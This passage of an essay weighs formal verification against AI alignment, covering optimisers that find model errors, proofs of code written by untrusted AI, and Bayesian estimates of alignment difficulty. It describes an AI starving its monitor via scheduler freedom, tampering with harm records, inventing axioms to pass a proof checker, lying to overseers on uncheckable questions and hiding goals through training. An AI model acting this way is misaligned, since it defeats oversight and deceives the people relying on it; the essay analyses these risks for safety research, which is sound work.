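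Small risks also add up over many actions, just as small errors in a world model do. An assistant that answers a million questions would need a risk of about one in a hundred million per answer to hold the total risk near 1 per cent.

The proposal is still valuable because it turns uncertainty about the world into a number that a gatekeeper could use. It also doesn't require developers to define harm. But they would need a source of data about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to later work. Specifying harm would still be a problem, because developers would have to decide who labels the examples.

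The labels also create a weakness. One theory might describe when harm happens and another when somebody records it, and no evidence can distinguish them as long as the records are accurate. If an AI system disables the recording, the evidence starts to favour the theory about recording. A small α keeps both theories in the set, and the guard can then block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

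The assumption that one of the candidate theories is true becomes harder to defend as a system deals with more of the outside world. It is reasonable for a gambling machine with 1,024 possible settings, but nobody has a complete theory of how people respond to advice. Bengio and colleagues list working with partial theories as an open problem.

### Why an optimiser finds the errors

An AI system that searches for good plans can find unsafe ones that a model wrongly approves, even if the model is right about almost all plans. Suppose one plan in a hundred is unsafe, and the model wrongly approves one in a thousand of the unsafe plans. A randomly chosen plan that the model approves then has about a one in 100,000 chance of being unsafe.

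Now suppose an AI system examines a million plans and proposes the approved plan with the highest score. Some 10,000 of the plans are unsafe, and the model approves about ten of those. If skipping precautions saves time or money, unsafe plans will tend to score well, and one of the ten may easily have the highest score. A wide search for a high score is enough to produce this result, even if the system has no wish to do harm, and a more capable system will search more widely.

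Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Jia and Rinard's attack on verified image classifiers is a small example, because rounding errors that almost never matter became decisive when someone searched for them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue similarly that a driving simulator may predict one driving program's accident rate very accurately but be wrong about the next program, which might confuse human drivers with odd behavior that the simulator doesn't include.

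If a safety rule looks correct but contains an error, a planner that obeys the rule can make the error more dangerous. A cautious human driver might stay 120 metres behind the car in front and never discover that *c* was too low. A planner that minimises journey time will often follow at exactly 83.2 metres, where the error causes a crash. If the model also overestimates the grip on one road surface, the planner will calculate that it can go faster there and choose roads with that surface.

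One reply is to confine plans to conditions in which people have tested the model well. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest adding to the specification a requirement that the system never leave the domain in which its theories are known to be accurate. The model can be used to check this requirement without circularity. Suppose the system starts inside the tested region, and the model is right about the next step from any point there. If the model predicts that the next step also ends inside the region, then it does. By induction, the same argument applies to each later step, so the proof never relies on a prediction from outside the region.

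This reply is strong for a train or an industrial process. Engineers can, for example, test a train's brakes at every permitted speed, add a margin for measurement error and forbid higher speeds. Dalrymple's plan for ARIA also included monitors that check whether incoming data still fit the model, especially the claims the safety proof depends on.

However, the model has to be right everywhere in the region, not just on average, because an optimiser will look for the exceptions. The region's definition also has to include every condition that matters. If engineers tested a car at all permitted speeds but only in summer, a region defined by speed alone will include icy roads, even though the car was never tested on them. For a grid, someone has to decide whether the first week of a lockdown is inside the region, and the decision may depend on facts nobody thought to record.

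The method of Bengio and colleagues could draw part of this boundary automatically. Plausible theories tend to agree about situations that the data cover well and disagree elsewhere, so a guard that uses the worst plausible prediction will often block plans that go far beyond the evidence. But computing the plausibility of every theory is impractical, so they expect to estimate it with a neural network, which would make errors of its own. They ask how anyone could make sure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the estimate.

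Confinement to tested conditions also becomes more limiting as a system becomes more general. A train loses little by staying within tested speeds, but a research system has to work in conditions nobody has tested. For an assistant, even defining a tested region is hard. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ sequences of fifty words, so nearly every long answer is new. Before a proof could begin, the world model would have to include enough about people to determine whether a new answer resembles a tested one in the ways that affect its reader.

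## What do these successes show about how hard alignment is?

Proofs that can't cover an assistant's conversations may still change how much harm a misaligned assistant would cause. They may also be evidence about how hard alignment is, but that is a separate question. A bank that buys a better safe loses less to dishonest staff, but it learns nothing about how hard it is to hire honest staff. People who argue from verified software to AI safety often confuse the two questions.

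### Work from an untrusted author

If a proof checker accepts a program and the trusted base is sound, the proved property holds regardless of the author's intentions. This reasoning covers any work for which someone can write an exact test of success, such as a cryptographic library, a compiler, a mathematical theorem, or a timetable in which no two trains may occupy the same section of track.

These successes don't cover writing the specification or most of what people ask AI systems to do, such as giving medical advice, summarising a report or choosing a research project. In the revised plan for ARIA, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. The plan doesn't require anyone to trust the AI agents blindly, but Ammann concedes that their usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The plan lists as an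 open question whether to assume that the most capable models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

A proof also covers only the finished program, not the work that produced it. An agent that spends eleven hours verifying a cryptographic library can use a computer the whole time, and a theorem about the library doesn't limit what else the agent does with that computer.

An unaligned author may have a lot of freedom even within the finished program. For example, the original abstract specification of seL4 left open which ready thread the scheduler runs next. An untrusted AI that had to meet only this specification could write a scheduler that never runs one particular program, such as the one that monitors the AI, and the proof would still be valid.

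The maximum program's specification fully determines the result but covers nothing else. If the programming language allows it, the program could meet this specification and still send a copy of the list to a stranger, or take a year to finish whenever the list contains a certain number. Engineers can add requirements about time, memory and network access, but each requirement only rules out a problem that somebody has thought of.

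Small freedoms can also add up. Suppose a company lets an AI system order parts, with a proof that every part meets the technical standard and costs at most 2 per cent more than the cheapest offer. If the cheapest offers for a year's parts come to £50 million, the system can overspend by £1 million to benefit a favoured supplier without breaking the rule. The problem is visible only across many orders, not in any single one. The company could limit each supplier's share, but it would have to suspect favouritism first.

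Proof checking may help a little with alignment. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that models have become misaligned simply because their training allowed *reward hacking*, or scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task. Dalrymple told ARIA that feedback from a proof checker is much harder to exploit than feedback from tests. Training on proof-checked tasks might therefore remove one source of misalignment. But the agents in an early version of CryptoProver invented axioms to get their proofs accepted, so a task with loose rules about assumptions would reward the same behavior. A checker also can't score the many tasks that have no specification.

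### Limiting the damage

Verified infrastructure can reduce the harm a misaligned system does, even if nobody has verified that system. The rebuilt helicopter kept flying normally while hackers controlled some of its software. The same separation between software components could stop an AI system that tries to reach a flight computer or a power grid.

How much protection verified software gives depends on what other ways attackers have to break in. Suppose that of 100 successful break-ins, 60 exploit faults in software, and 40 use stolen passwords, excessive permissions or deceived employees. Perfectly verified software would prevent the 60 if those attackers kept to their methods, but it might prevent none if they could all switch to another method. Most human attackers have limited time and skill, so many would probably give up. A very capable AI system would be better at switching, so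 the benefit is least certain for the systems that cause the most concern.

In 2026, AI agents accessed external systems they were not supposed to, and developers attributed several of these cases to misconfigured tests, which a proof about code does not rule out. Proofs can cover configurations too, as the HACMS researchers showed with their diagram of components, but someone must first write down which connections should exist and check that the diagram includes everything attached to the machine.

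An AI system can do harm without getting past a computer's defences. For example, it could give a minister subtly bad advice through a channel its owners opened for it, and a more secure kernel wouldn't prevent that. So this inference holds only for harm that requires getting past those defences.

### Does success at proof show that effort is enough?

Proofs about real software once took so much work that few people attempted them, but AI agents now finish some in hours or weeks. An optimist could conclude that other assurance problems that look hopeless, including alignment, may also be solved once people and machines put enough work into them.

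After these successes, "nobody could ever afford to do it" is a weak objection to proving things about software, and researchers should be wary of similar objections elsewhere.

The successes come from problems that people chose because they could specify them. ML-KEM has an official definition, and a near mid-air collision is defined by distances in feet. The proofs for the Paris Métro cover collisions but not punctuality. Ammann excludes chatbots from her approach, and her plan for ARIA starts with cybersecurity partly because the prospects for progress there look unusually strong. These are sensible choices for building something useful, but they make the results a poor sample of assurance problems in general.

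Suppose there are 1,000 assurance problems worth solving, and people can write exact specifications for 100 of them. Researchers attempt 50 of those 100 and succeed with 45. Their 90 per cent success rate is a fair estimate for the other 50 specifiable problems if those are about as hard, but it is compatible with any success rate for the remaining 900. More successes of the same kind would make the estimate for specifiable problems more precise but would not narrow the range for the rest.

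Effort may also pay off less reliably in alignment, because people may struggle to spot the mistakes of a system more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) observes that a chess novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster can easily spot a novice's. A proof checker removes this difficulty in formal verification, so every failed proof attempt gives a reliable signal.

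Hubinger argues that anyone overseeing a system smarter than themselves lacks this signal, since the system's work may contain problems too subtle for them to catch. More effort could then produce a system that is better at looking aligned. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Sammy Martin similarly writes that a technique too weak to align very powerful AI will still make systems appear aligned in the short term.

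### Does the part nobody can specify show that alignment is hard?

A pessimist can instead read the same record as evidence that alignment is very hard, because alignment may be the part that verification hasn't reached. After decades of work and much help from AI, researchers have verified kernels, ciphers and some controllers, but nobody can write a usable specification of "cause no serious harm".

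This argument assumes that a system needs a formal specification of good behaviour to behave well. Nobody has a formal definition of a cat, but neural networks recognise cats well because they learn from examples. Developers align language models in a similar way. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In *constitutional AI*, much of the feedback comes from an AI system that follows written principles in ordinary language.

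According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, prominent researchers were still debating in 2019 whether people could ever get AI to understand human values. Training on vast amounts of human writing has since given language models much of that understanding. In January 2026 Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He had designed ARIA's programme around formal specifications, but Transformer reports that he finds current models more aligned than he anticipated, so he was impressed by how trained models behave rather than by any proofs about them.

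*Alignment will happen by default* reports less reward hacking than its author expected from reinforcement learning, with improvement in every release. *Dialogue*, an online debate in which Dalrymple took part, starts from the bolder thesis that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models came to grasp what it means to be good instead of merely mirroring human values. This claim is much harder to test than a rate of reward hacking, because a model that mirrors human values very well would give most of the same answers.

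These observations refute the argument from specification, but they don't show that training will be enough. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

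The missing specification does show that alignment will be hard to *prove*. A network may recognise every cat it is ever shown, even if no one could prove in advance that it would. Similarly, developers might align a very capable system without being able to prove that they had. How much the lack of proof matters depends on how bad a mistake would be. People trust a surgeon because of her training and record, but her mistakes can't endanger everyone at once, as those of a very capable AI system might.

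### How far the record should move an estimate

A simple calculation shows how little the successes reveal about alignment difficulty. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that alignment is hard and that it is easy. She judges that the successes in verification had a probability of 0.90 if alignment is hard and 0.95 if it is easy. By Bayes' rule, the probability that alignment is hard, given the successes, is

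(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.486.

Her estimate falls from 50 per cent to 48.6 per cent. The inputs are only illustrative, but there are good reasons to make them nearly equal. Exact specifications and reliable checkers make proofs possible whether alignment is hard or easy, and even a sceptic like Dickson expected AI to get better at theorem proving. The inputs differ slightly partly because agents followed instructions through weeks of work on large projects, which is a little more likely if models are easy to steer.

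For the estimate to fall to 25 per cent, the successes would have to be three times as likely if alignment is easy as if it is hard. If their probability is 0.95 in the easy case, it would have to be about 0.32 in the hard case. She would have to believe that hard alignment would probably have prevented people from verifying kernels and ciphers, and it is difficult to see why it would.

Counting the successes separately doesn't help much either. Ten independent pieces of evidence this strong would reduce the estimate to 36.8 per cent, but the kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries are far from independent. Once someone knows that proof works for well-specified code, she would expect another verified library about equally under either hypothesis.

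The pessimist's evidence, the lack of a specification for serious harm, is just as weak. Suppose this lack had a probability of 0.95 if alignment is hard and 0.90 if it is easy. Including it brings the estimate back to exactly 50 per cent.

### Where this falls on scales of difficulty

Researchers have published scales that describe more precisely how hard alignment might be. Anthropic, for example, describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing techniques such as RLHF and constitutional AI are already largely sufficient for alignment. In intermediate ones, alignment requires a substantial scientific and engineering effort. In pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable, so people must not develop very advanced AI.

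Martin divides the range into ten levels, according to which technique is enough to align AI that could transform the world. The follow-up essay *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes the failures that people might see at each stage. This table condenses both:

| Level | What is enough | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | ordinary training, with feedback from people or from AI if needed | the system pursues a crude goal, such as user engagement, and makes no effort to hide it |
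| 4–5 | AI assistance for people supervising work they can't judge alone | the system lies when nobody can check the answer yet |
| 6 | tools that detect deception in the system's internal processing | the system behaves well for a long time while waiting for an opportunity |
| 7 | experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain | the system sabotages its own training to protect its goal |
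| 8–9 | a theory developed in advance, or a replacement for deep learning | methods that worked on weaker systems suddenly stop working |
| 10 | nothing | alignment is impossible in principle |

None of the ten levels has formal verification as its technique, so the successes don't show where alignment falls on the scale. The invented axioms in CryptoProver belong near the top of the table, because they were a crude way to get a good score and a simple check exposed them. But they are weak evidence, since systems at every level might make mistakes like that before they became capable of anything subtler.

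Verification would matter more at some levels than at others. At level 7, researchers have to contain systems that routinely defeat oversight, and verified kernels and access controls would help them do it. At level 8 and above, Martin assumes that people can no longer contain such systems, so a secure kernel would not be enough. At level 9, developers have to abandon deep learning. Tegmark's proposal to deploy verified code instead of neural networks would do that, but Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such code can't compete at what machine learning does best.

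Verified software could also lower the level of alignment techniques that people need. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* measures difficulty partly by the tasks an aligned AI would have to perform to reduce the overall risk from AI. One of its examples is quickly and cheaply improving cyber defence until a system can withstand any attacker. A proof checker can confirm much of that work, so developers might be able to safely use an AI aligned with only the techniques of the first three levels to do it. This is the best argument that progress in verification makes the overall problem easier, and the proofs about Signal and SymCrypt give it some support.

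However, the same list includes predicting the long-term consequences of political decisions, and no checker can confirm such a prediction in advance. According to the essay, people who expect alignment to be hard tend to think more powerful interventions are necessary, partly because they worry more about unaligned systems others might build. They can therefore welcome verified software and still think most of the risk remains.

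### Observations that would carry more weight

Good behaviour from today's models is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Anthropic warns, the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. A second calculation shows how much the strength of this evidence then depends on the quality of the test.

Suppose a new model has a hidden harmful goal with probability 0.5 if alignment is hard and 0.05 if it is easy. An audit detects such a goal, if there is one, one time in five and never raises a false alarm. If we again start with a 50 per cent probability that alignment is hard, finding a hidden goal raises it to 91 per cent. Finding nothing lowers it only to 47.6 per cent, because the audit would usually find nothing whether alignment is hard or easy. If the audit caught nine hidden goals in ten, finding nothing would lower the probability to 36.5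 per cent.

Researchers can measure how good an audit is by training models to have hidden goals and checking how many of those goals the auditors find. These models are one kind of what alignment researchers call *model organisms*. The method resembles putting old bugs back into Signal's code and has the same weakness, because the goals that researchers think of planting may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

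In early 2024, Hubinger considered three ways training might produce misaligned goals. He gave the highest probability of catastrophe, 20 to 25 per cent, to extensive reinforcement learning on tasks that require influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. These tasks reward gathering resources and power, and a system that learns to want them has a reason to hide this until after training. He thinks developers have hardly tested this danger because they have done little training of that kind. If several generations of systems trained to run businesses for months passed audits with a high detection rate, that would be much better evidence that alignment is easy than another formally verified software library.

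He revised his own estimate in response to a relevant observation. He had put the probability of catastrophe from scaling up pretraining alone, in which a model only learns to predict text, at 5 to 10 per cent. He lowered it to between 1 and 5 per cent after models grew substantially but remained predictors instead of becoming agents with their own goals.

Honesty on questions nobody can check yet would also be informative. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes a hypothetical assistant that is always accurate when people can verify its answers. But when asked whether a new economic policy will raise the deficit, it gives the false answer its overseers would like to hear, because nobody will know the truth for years. Researchers could collect a model's answers to many such questions and score them once the facts are known. They would have to separate lies from honest mistakes, perhaps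 by checking whether the errors lean towards what the overseers believed. If these errors leaned that way no more than errors on immediately checkable questions did, that would be evidence against the failure expected at levels 4 and 5.

Verification researchers could give an AI system a specification that experts consider complete and ask it to write a program that satisfies the proof checker but does hidden harm. Reviewers who don't know which programs contain sabotage would then try to find it. This would measure how much protection a proof gives against a system inclined to sabotage, though not whether training produces such systems. The protection would probably be quite different for a cipher, where the specification fixes every bit of the output, than for a program that orders parts.
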